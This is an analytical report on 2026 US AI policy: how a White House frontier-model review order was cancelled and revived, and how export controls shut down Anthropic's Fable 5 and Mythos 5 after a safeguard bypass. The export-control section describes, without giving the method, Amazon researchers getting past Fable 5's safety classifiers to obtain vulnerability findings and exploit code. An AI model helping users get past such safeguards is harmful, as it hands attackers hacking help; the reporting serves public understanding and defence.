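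Two unnamed senior officials described three camps in the administration. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the president's former AI adviser, wanted light rules. Pete Hegseth and Emil Michael, who had led the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic, wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a middle position, favouring a voluntary system. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had suggested a process closer to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines, and Wiles publicly rebuked him for it (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*).

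### From draft to signature

The White House shared a draft with private-sector representatives late on Tuesday 19 May, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The White House also briefed Anthropic, Google, xAI and several trade groups that week, according to a Washington Post story carried by The Daily Record as *Trump delays executive order on AI oversight hours before planned signing* (2026). Cairncross and two other officials briefed Sacks separately. Sacks told them that he "could live with the order" but wanted to shorten the time companies would have to share their models, according to an unnamed person cited in Raw Story's *Trump's abrupt reversal on popular AI policy caught insiders off guard*.

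On Wednesday the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the Oval Office for the following afternoon. The invitation to Anthropic, which was suing the government, went to Dario Amodei. Officials and companies were still discussing details that day. Sacks began to raise objections that night and phoned the president on Thursday morning. *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) quotes a senior White House official who said Sacks had called without telling even his own staff and had "derailed it". Some executives were already on planes when the White House called off the ceremony.

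Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. "I really thought that could have been a blocker," he added. The draft leaked the next day.

Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross then revived the order, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, which relies on unnamed officials and others familiar with the talks. Executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration it could not put the matter off forever, because their models were becoming more powerful. Officials worked through the weekend and met on Monday 1 June, with Sacks joining by phone. Trump approved the order that night because he felt enough of the industry would accept a 30-day window. Aides finished the wording on Tuesday morning, and he signed the order that day without a ceremony.

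### What the callers reportedly argued

The accounts of Sacks's call are the most detailed. He reportedly told Trump that companies were already cooperating, that government review before release would slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system might become mandatory. Cai and colleagues cite three unnamed people, including a senior White House official, for his part in the cancellation. Sacks did not respond to their request for comment, but he has since written publicly that he took part in discussions about the order.

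The evidence about Musk and Zuckerberg is weaker. The Washington Post reported that they too called Trump before he cancelled, and that the three calls together convinced him. They warned that the review system could slow AI development, according to The Decoder's summary of the coverage, *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. Semafor, citing unnamed sources, also reported that all three men had persuaded the White House, with help from sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office.

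Musk and Meta both deny it. "This is false. I still don't know what was in that executive order," Musk wrote on X, adding that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta said Zuckerberg had also spoken to Trump only after that decision, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, an AFP report. Musk's claim not to know what was in the order is a little surprising because the White House had briefed xAI that week, though his staff may not have passed on the details.

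Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reports that Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg all spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Trump made his decision during the same hours, so Musk and Zuckerberg could have spoken to him just before or just after it. Nobody has published call logs, and no named person who heard the conversations has described them. Sacks's call probably happened much as reported, but it is uncertain whether Musk and Zuckerberg did anything to stop the order.

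### Comparing the two texts

Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the whole May draft, so anyone can compare it with the signed order, which the White House published as Executive Order 14409.

| Provision | May draft | Order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before "other trusted partners" receive a model | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Participation by developers | Voluntary | Voluntary |
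| Who decides which models count as covered frontier models | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), in consultation with other officials | The same |
| Who selects the trusted partners | The government and the developer together | The same |
| Mandatory licensing | Not authorised by this section | The same, word for word |
| Commerce Department's part | Officials consult the director of its standards institute | Officials consult the commerce secretary, through that director |
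| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Led by the Treasury | The same |
| What happens if tests show that a model is dangerous | Nothing specified | Nothing specified |

The sections on protecting government networks and prosecuting hackers also stayed the same, apart from small changes such as "United States" for "U.S.". BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, found only two notable differences: the shorter window and the addition of the commerce secretary. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, called the two texts "nearly identical".

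Sacks and others cited the order's licensing clause as a reassurance. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports, citing an unnamed source, that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pushed for the clause. If so, they had succeeded before the ceremony was cancelled, since the clause was already in the May draft. After the signing, Sacks wrote that the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). That overstates the clause, under which nothing *in that section* authorises mandatory licensing. Another section preserves whatever powers agencies already have by law. The order therefore left the government free to use export controls, as it did against Anthropic ten days later.

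### How much the shorter window mattered

Sacks called the cut from 90 to 30 days a "game changer", because AI companies could now take part without delaying their releases. The 60-day difference is significant for a company that releases models every few months. The shorter period would also give officials fewer models to test at once. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which advocates voluntary evaluation, has noted that developers recently released six models within three months. If all six had qualified and spent the full period with the government, officials would have had about six models to examine at once under the draft, but only about two under the signed order.

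But both figures are maximums in a voluntary scheme. The leaked draft allowed access for "up to" 90 days, so a developer could have offered ten, although some news reports described the 90 days as a requirement. The day before the planned signing, one person told the Washington Post that companies were expected to commit to about two weeks. A maximum might still have mattered, because officials could have pressed companies for all the time the text allowed.

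In both texts, the review period ends when the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Many reports also got this wrong, saying it ends with the model's public release. The public may have to wait longer, so Sacks's claim that reviews will cause no delay is true only if a developer would have kept the model in-house for those 30 days anyway.

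Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the shorter window a "minor win" for the technology industry. He thought Sacks had prevailed on timing but "lost the war" when Trump signed practically the same document. His assessment seems about right. *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, similarly describes some concessions around an unchanged core.

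An unnamed source told Axios that Sacks had also secured agreement that the order should apply only to advanced models, a less visible change that may prove more important. Sacks wrote that participants in the discussions had agreed to cover only a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and not incremental updates to existing models. The order contains no such limit and leaves the threshold to the NSA director. Few models will face review if the director follows the agreement, but developers will have no wording in the order to cite in an objection if the director does not.

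### A divided industry

OpenAI had supported the outline of the order. The week before Trump cancelled it, the company's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, told reporters that OpenAI wanted to innovate "in concert with the government". Kahn reports that Anthropic had also indicated it was in favour. Gizmodo nonetheless described the cancellation as the latest example of the administration giving the AI industry what it wanted. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order that Trump later signed (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*).

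Of the five companies invited to the ceremony, only Meta was also reported to have helped stop it. Zuckerberg reportedly lobbied against the order, though Meta denies that he spoke to Trump before the cancellation. The others reported to have helped stop it were Sacks, an investor and former official, and xAI, which was not invited.

This makes it hard to argue that "industry" captured the decision. Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture requires a shift in policy towards the industry's interest, and here companies disagreed about what that interest was. It is more accurate to say that one faction held up for twelve days an order that several leading developers were ready to accept. The order's supporters also had their own interests. A company that already works closely with the NSA might benefit from a system in which officials help choose who gets early access to powerful models.

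Industry had also influenced the order before anyone phoned the president. Three people told Cai and colleagues that industry officials had pushed to cut the review window from 90 days to 14, and one said the officials had also asked for the intelligence agencies to lead the reviews. By Tuesday the draft gave the NSA director the final say over which models were covered, although the intelligence agencies wanted that role too. The window was eventually set at 30 days, between the draft's figure and industry's request. So the main change after the calls, a shorter window, was one that many companies had already sought in ordinary meetings.

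The calls may also have prevented a stricter order. Hegseth and Michael wanted stronger controls, and that week more than 60 conservative figures, including Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, had urged the president to require government testing and approval of powerful models. Axios' source credited Sacks with keeping the framework voluntary while others pushed to make it mandatory. The draft framework was already voluntary, so comparing the two texts cannot show whether he blocked a stricter version during the negotiations.

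### Sacks's roles and investments

Sacks held no full-time government job when he called. From the start of Trump's second term he had been the White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency as a special government employee, a status for outside experts who temporarily advise the government. He was unpaid and could keep working in private business. Reuters reported that he left that post in March 2026 to co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a committee of industry and academic experts. Trump had just named Zuckerberg to the council but not Musk or OpenAI's Sam Altman, according to Goldman (2026), in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*.

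Sacks still had an insider's access. Officials briefed him on a draft that other departments had reportedly not reviewed, he could reach the president on the morning of the signing, and he joined the meeting that revived the order. OpenAI and Anthropic had negotiated over the wording for weeks, but nobody has reported that either company's chief executive spoke to Trump that morning.

NPR reported in December 2025 that Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, had kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI (Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025)). The White House had given him two ethics waivers that March, saying that he had sold or was selling most of his AI and cryptocurrency assets and that the rest were "not so substantial" as to influence his work. The New York Times examined those waivers in *Silicon Valley’s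 Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025).

Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called Sacks's waivers "sham ethics waivers". In her view, they told him he would not be prosecuted for actions that would ordinarily break the criminal law on conflicts of interest. According to a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website, the public could not check the claims in his cryptocurrency waiver because his financial disclosure form was not public. In a September 2025 letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2025), senators also asked Sacks whether he had stayed in his temporary role longer than the law allowed.

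Sacks replied on his podcast that he had sold holdings worth hundreds of millions of dollars and that public service had cost him a lot of money. He said the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers and found no conflict among his firm's investments. Dozens of his friends in the technology industry defended him, including Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, who wrote that he had "never seen him sharper or more necessary".

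His strongest defence of the May call is that he had sold his stakes in Meta and xAI, the two developers whose leaders reportedly opposed the order alongside him. He could still have gained indirectly, because Craft Ventures' investments include Replit, a start-up that makes AI coding tools, and such companies may benefit when new models come out sooner. But for an investor with hundreds of holdings, the gain from a shorter voluntary window for a few models would be small and hard to predict.

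Sacks's long-standing beliefs explain the call better than his conflicts of interest do. He had opposed AI regulation for years, and he gave Trump the same warnings he gave everyone else. Even Bannon, one of his fiercest critics, told NPR that his bigger problem with Sacks was "his judgment", rather than the conflicts of interest. An adviser's sincere views can still serve his industry, which scholars call cultural capture, and ethics waivers can't address that kind of influence.

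### Whether Trump needed persuading

Trump may have cancelled the order mainly because he disliked it. One person familiar with the events told Axios that the president "just hates regulation". His record supports this. He repealed President Biden's AI order within hours of returning to office and signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025. When Politico asked the day after the cancellation whether technology executives had complained to him, he answered, "I was hearing concerns, but I was also seeing the concerns myself" (Burns, Miller and Haslett, in *Trump had ‘many’ concerns about AI draft policy order*).

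The unnamed sources on both sides had reasons to tell the story as they did. The official who said Sacks "derailed" the order was close to staff the cancellation had blindsided and embarrassed. The person who emphasized Trump's dislike of regulation also dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted", and so had a reason to present the cancellation as the president's own choice.

Trump was ready to host a signing on Wednesday and refused to sign on Thursday, after his staff had spent weeks on the draft and invited the guests. Sacks's intervention is the best-documented explanation for the overnight change, which Trump's general dislike of regulation does not explain. Hall and Deardorff's work on lobbying suggests why a short call might have been enough, since lobbyists are most useful to officials who already agree with them. Trump probably had doubts that his staff had contained,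 and Sacks gave him arguments for acting on them.

Four people told Cai and colleagues that the delay was partly due to several chief executives being unable to attend the signing ceremony at such short notice. Their absence could well have made it easier to cancel. But Trump could have rescheduled the ceremony if attendance had been the main problem, and he eventually signed the order without one.

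Trump signed the order on 2 June, which limits how much influence can be attributed to the calls. They probably delayed the order by twelve days. They may also have helped to shorten the review window, although industry had already been asking for that. They did not stop Trump from approving a voluntary review run by the NSA, which Sacks had reportedly warned him against.

### Policy by phone call

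Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) published the best-known criticism of the episode before the order was revived. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, they argued that Trump had cancelled about the mildest response to the dangers of frontier AI that the government could write. Most of the draft concerned the government's own defences, and its drafters had already addressed the fear of compulsory licensing in the text. If a few calls could stop even that order, they concluded, the administration had no reliable way to settle disagreements about frontier AI, and its policy would depend on "whomever the president happened to talk to last".

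They accepted the objections that a 90-day wait would be costly in a fast-moving market, that a voluntary programme can become the model for a mandatory one, and that officials who help select trusted partners can favour some companies over others. But they thought cancelling the order would make arbitrary treatment more likely, because the government would still seek access to powerful models through private arrangements, on terms that changed from case to case. They wanted Congress to provide stable rules instead.

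The revival a week later suggests that the administration had some way to resolve the dispute. Senior aides reopened the text, listened to companies and held a meeting that included the main opponent. But the outcome depended on a few people with access to the president, and nobody published the competing arguments or explained the choice of 30 days.

The reasonable case for last-minute consultation rests largely on how the White House had handled the draft. Officials had kept it secret and reportedly skipped the normal review by other departments. Outside representatives received a draft less than two days before the signing. Questions remained about why the Treasury should lead work on software flaws, and whether the review would prevent companies from sharing models with allied governments for their own tests. A president who hears a serious objection the night before a signing should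 be willing to wait. The delay was also short, and the system was voluntary, so it could work only if companies chose to join.

That last argument is weaker if the companies were willing to take part, and a senior official who plainly supported the original version told Politico that all of them had committed to comply with it. Sacks also had a chance to object when officials briefed him earlier in the week. And a phone call is a poor way to consult, because only people who can reach the president take part and nobody else can respond to them. The White House could have posted the draft for two weeks, heard the same complaint about the 90 days, and given OpenAI, Meta and Bannon's co-signatories an equal chance to comment.

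Public comment might also have drawn more attention to the clauses that nobody changed. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, told O'Brien that he welcomed the voluntary approach but worried about how much discretion the NSA director would have. He feared that the government could "weaponize" that discretion against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic. Shortening the window does not reduce that risk.

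## The export-control order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed the voluntary review order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used compulsory export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the US government had never before used export controls to halt an AI model that the public was already using. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June.

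The order followed a warning to officials from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Within about a day of the warning, officials had put pressure on Anthropic.

### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which trusted organisations use Anthropic's strongest models to find and repair software flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its most important safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that anyone who got past them would probably still get nothing dangerous. At the launch, Anthropic warned that it was probably impossible to protect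 any model completely against safeguard bypasses, which are ways of getting a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block.

Amazon's researchers found a bypass almost immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next, based on conversations with more than half a dozen people involved. Two unnamed sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that the company promptly notified Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a previously scheduled call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading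 the government's response to Mythos, and Jassy spoke to him the same day. Jassy reportedly also stressed his concern about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other developers.

Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, give a different account of how the episode began. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told them that the administration had asked the company for feedback. If so, Amazon was responding to a request rather than lobbying. The two accounts could both be true if officials had asked earlier and Jassy gave the feedback when he happened to be on the phone.

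At least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Nobody has publicly identified the companies, so it is unclear whether any compete directly with Anthropic.

By Friday morning Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and chief of staff Susie Wiles were meeting about the model. WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that officials asked the NSA to help review the problem, and that the agency said it believed someone could strip away Fable 5's safeguards. An unnamed Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without giving further details. Amodei then joined three calls with Lutnick, Bessent, Cairncross and others.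 He argued that the bypass was specific and much less dangerous than one that would remove all the safeguards, but he did not persuade them.

Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline.

White House officials later described the order as a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate, while the company emphasized the 90-minute ultimatum. The two accounts are compatible, because the deadline would have passed at about 2:30 and the letter came nearly three hours later. Officials gave Anthropic more time than they had threatened to, though still only an afternoon.

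### What Amazon stood to gain or lose

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023. It also supplies Anthropic with computing power and sells Anthropic's models to its cloud customers, but it competes with Anthropic through its own Nova models.

Most of these interests gave Amazon reasons not to provoke a shutdown. Anthropic had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and was preparing to list its shares, so a ban on its best models threatened an investment worth far more than Amazon had paid. Amazon also could not sell Fable 5 while it was offline, and a few extra customers for Nova would hardly have made up for that. But Amazon runs computer systems for governments and large businesses, so it had an obvious reason to worry about a new hacking tool, and it was one of the first companies to use Mythos for defence.

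The warning was therefore more likely sincere than an attack on a rival. It is less clear whether Jassy expected the consequences. Herrera and Nolan thought he almost certainly knew about the tension between Anthropic and the administration. Amazon has said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. It stepped back from the negotiations after the order, and some of its employees joked that the company had "snitched". By the end of June, Amazon was working with Anthropic, Microsoft and Google on a common way to rate how serious a bypass is.

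If Jassy did say he was worried about every developer's models, officials turned a general warning into an order against one company. But people familiar with Amazon reported this remark, and by then Amazon had a reason to show that it had not singled out Anthropic. An administration official told Axios that other models did not threaten national security because none surpassed the standard Mythos had set.

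### The charge that Anthropic did not take it seriously

Officials blamed the order on Anthropic's response at least as much as on the bypass. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that none of this would have happened if it had fixed the problem or paused access. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official said that some colleagues had wanted to give Anthropic a chance and now regretted it. The official also accused the company of releasing the model despite knowing that a bypass was possible. A senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. David Sacks, the president's adviser, wrote on X that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that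 Amodei had refused.

Officials said Anthropic had told them that Amodei was at a wellness retreat on Friday and could not be reached. An Anthropic spokesperson called this "absolutely false". A person close to the company told Cai and Haslett that officials first asked for Amodei at around noon, that he was on the phone within 75 minutes, and that Anthropic offered them other senior leaders in the meantime.

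Anthropic replied more broadly that it had never refused to fix anything. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same night, reported that Anthropic staff, the US and British governments and outside organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. According to the company, none of them had found a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of hacking help at once. It argued that if a narrow bypass justified a recall, no developer could release a new model.

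Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that officials' reaction was "way out of line" with its findings, because the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders normally ask. Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not a randomly chosen reviewer. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, also signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

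Anthropic later published tests in which all eight other models it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. If those results are right, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners did not deny them any ability that this bypass exposed. Administration officials described a much more serious problem, telling Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. The government has not published evidence for this claim.

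The officials' best defence is that they could not know on Friday how much further an attacker might take the method. The NSA had told them the danger was real, and the person who disputed this was selling the model. It would have been defensible to request a pause in access for a few days while experts checked, but Lutnick imposed a licence requirement with no end date.

The officials' complaint that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the order of 2 June is harder to defend. That order is voluntary, and agencies had until August to design the tests it calls for. Multiple sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear Fable would be the first test case. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release, while another source close to the company said only that officials were told about it several times and did not object. On either account, officials had a chance to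 stop Fable 5 before the launch. The later discovery of a bypass was new information, but Anthropic had told everyone to expect one.

### How remote use of a model became an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which American products and technology need an export licence. Lutnick acted through an is-informed letter, in which the bureau privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for named exports. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a new rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports that the bureau has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. No earlier letter had covered every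 foreigner in the world.

Lutnick cited two legal authorities. One is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick mentioned that risk in the letter, a copy of which Reuters saw (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)), but he did not explain the basis for this finding or limit the order to those countries. The law firm Mayer Brown thought that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding some factual basis, but knew of no precedent for using such a finding against every foreign person regardless of country (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)).

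The other authority is section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick whether he had carried out the consultation and public notice that the statute requires before officials identify an emerging technology. In the same letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether the department had tested every developer's models against the same standard.

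Even with a valid authority, Commerce can license only exports. Anthropic runs its models on its own or its suppliers' computers, and customers in Toronto or Texas send questions and receive answers. To cover foreign nationals inside the United States, Lutnick relied on the deemed export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's home country, even if nothing leaves the United States. The order therefore applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

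The difficulty is whether giving someone access to Fable 5 counts as a "release". Giving a foreign engineer a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, is probably a release, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. But Fable 5's users never receive the weights. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the bureau decided in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to technology is not a release. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote use of controlled technology. The House would have had little reason to pass it if the bureau already had that power.

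Two arguments could support the government:

- **Copying through use.** Someone can ask a model an enormous number of questions and train another model on the answers, a method known as distillation. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. Remote use can therefore transfer some of the technology. The Harvard essay replies that people can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, with effort, and that the rules nevertheless do not treat sharing that version as a deemed export.
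- **Answers as technology.** Rozenshtein suggests that a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop controlled hacking tools. This avoids the problem of release, since the user plainly receives the answer. But it justifies blocking dangerous answers, and would justify blocking the whole model only if Anthropic's filters did not work. Lutnick's letter also controlled the models themselves and did not identify any such tools.

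Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" and thought it stronger than the one behind the Pentagon's designation. But Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Gizmodo reported that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser at the Commerce Department, wrote that the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all".

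If Phillips-Robins was right, Anthropic could have left Fable 5 running for ordinary users. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, mentions that shutting it down for everyone may also have served a political purpose, since it made the order's consequences impossible to ignore. But Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", and few companies would risk those by relying on a debatable interpretation of a letter they had received that afternoon.

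Commerce had a more consistent option. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could publish a control specifying the technical features that make a model dangerous. Every developer could then check its own models against the same threshold.

### The customer who sued

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, an American company whose software drafts and manages legal cases, was building Fable 5 into its products and employed developers in Canada. On 23 June it filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in the federal court in Washington, asking the court to strike down the order. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company also planned to seek an injunction.

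Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and that no existing export classification covered using a model in the cloud (TechRadar's *Way out of line*). It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from some emergency economic powers to protect the free exchange of ideas.

Legion dropped the suit after Lutnick lifted the controls, so no judge ruled on them. Its lawyer Diana Shutzer said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). The government had used a disputed power successfully, and it kept that power without having to defend it. It is unknown whether Anthropic would have sued if the order had lasted longer, but negotiating was probably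 faster, and the company was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts.

### What caused the order

#### A company's warning

Amazon's warning best explains the order's timing. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on Tuesday without any reported objection from the government, Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday, and Lutnick signed the order on Friday. Sacks wrote publicly that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had found the bypass, and Anthropic has also written that the order came after officials learned of Amazon's report. The evidence is stronger here than for most of the calls about the review order in May, because a named adviser and the company he was criticising agree on what prompted the government to act.

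The warning explains the terms of the order much less well. An American criminal could use a bypass as easily as a foreign spy, yet Lutnick barred only foreigners. The bypass concerned Fable 5's safeguards, but he also restricted Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was available only to selected partners.

Amazon probably had influence as defined here, since there would almost certainly have been no order that Friday without Amazon's warning. But that does not make this a case of regulatory capture, for which Carpenter and Moss require evidence that a company intended the policy and worked for it. No report suggests that Jassy asked for export controls or wanted Fable 5 withdrawn, though the unidentified callers may have wanted more than he did.

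#### Security agencies that already wanted controls

An earlier dispute over who could use Mythos helps explain the terms. Some weeks before the launch, Anthropic gave the administration a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, that it wanted to add to Glasswing, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials that about 50 more had received access. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. News reports identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that this damaged security officials' trust in Anthropic, and that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

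The Post's story relied on anonymous sources and made Amazon's warning seem less decisive. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* pointed out that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the newspaper. But Axios separately reported, citing the White House, that the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier over the same access problem. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that Anthropic had cut off the telecommunications company without any such threat.

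This would explain why Lutnick included Mythos 5, why he chose a power that covers foreigners and why he cited military intelligence. It also fits the reason an official gave on the day of the order, which didn't depend on whether Anthropic fixed the bypass. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks (Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026)).

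The evidence that a China-linked group had already used the bypass is much weaker. Unnamed sources told Semafor that the government suspected this, but Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

The agencies' wishes alone had not been enough, however, since the administration had approved the 111 organisations and let Anthropic launch Fable 5. Security officials seem to have had a proposal ready, and Amazon's report gave them an opportunity to use it.

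#### Hostility from the Pentagon dispute

Officials deny that the order was connected to the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Sacks rejected the idea publicly, and a White House official told Axios that the Pentagon fight was "completely unrelated". The White House had led the effort to repair relations with Anthropic that spring. Cai and Haslett name no one from the Pentagon among the participants in Friday's meeting and calls.

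Still, the Pentagon's leaders welcomed the result. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote of the decision to throw Anthropic out that "every passing day proves why that was the right move". Others in the administration judged the company by its manner and its politics. According to Axios, after the shutdown they resented its decision to enlist a cybersecurity expert they regarded as a "radical Democrat". A source familiar with the administration's thinking said that, since perfect safeguards may be impossible, the solution might simply be a change of attitude that left everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy", which is not something a company can test its model for.

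Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Outsiders still cannot be sure. Hostility alone would not explain why officials waited until Amazon called, or why they lifted the order within three weeks. It more likely made them trust Amodei less when he told them that the bypass was minor. If they had liked Anthropic, they might have accepted his offer to explain, or asked for a quiet fix over the weekend. The best available test of this is how they treated other developers with similar problems.

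### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic had far more access to the government after the order than Legion or any other customer did. Over the first weekend, Lutnick spoke several times with Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, and Sarah Heck, its head of policy. The company sent senior technical staff to Washington, where they met Cairncross and Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. A person close to the company told Reuters that its staff had met officials almost every day.

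The talks had stalled by Tuesday. Press accounts said officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, but many security experts think no current model can have such safeguards. By Thursday the two sides were reportedly working on an agreement that included a joint method for judging how dangerous any future bypass would be.

On 26 June Lutnick partly relaxed the order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a letter in which he let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, and to the foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic. He cited "significant progress" and wrote that appropriate safeguards were now in place. He left Fable 5 restricted and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Restoring the more dangerous version first was reasonable if the aim was to help vetted defenders,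 and it also gave officials the control over Mythos users that they had complained of losing.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

The technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained in close collaboration with the government. It blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic wrote that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the researchers thought that of the old safeguards, the department's own specialists did not share the alarm that led to the order. But this is Anthropic's summary of their opinion, and the company had a strong incentive to present it favorably.

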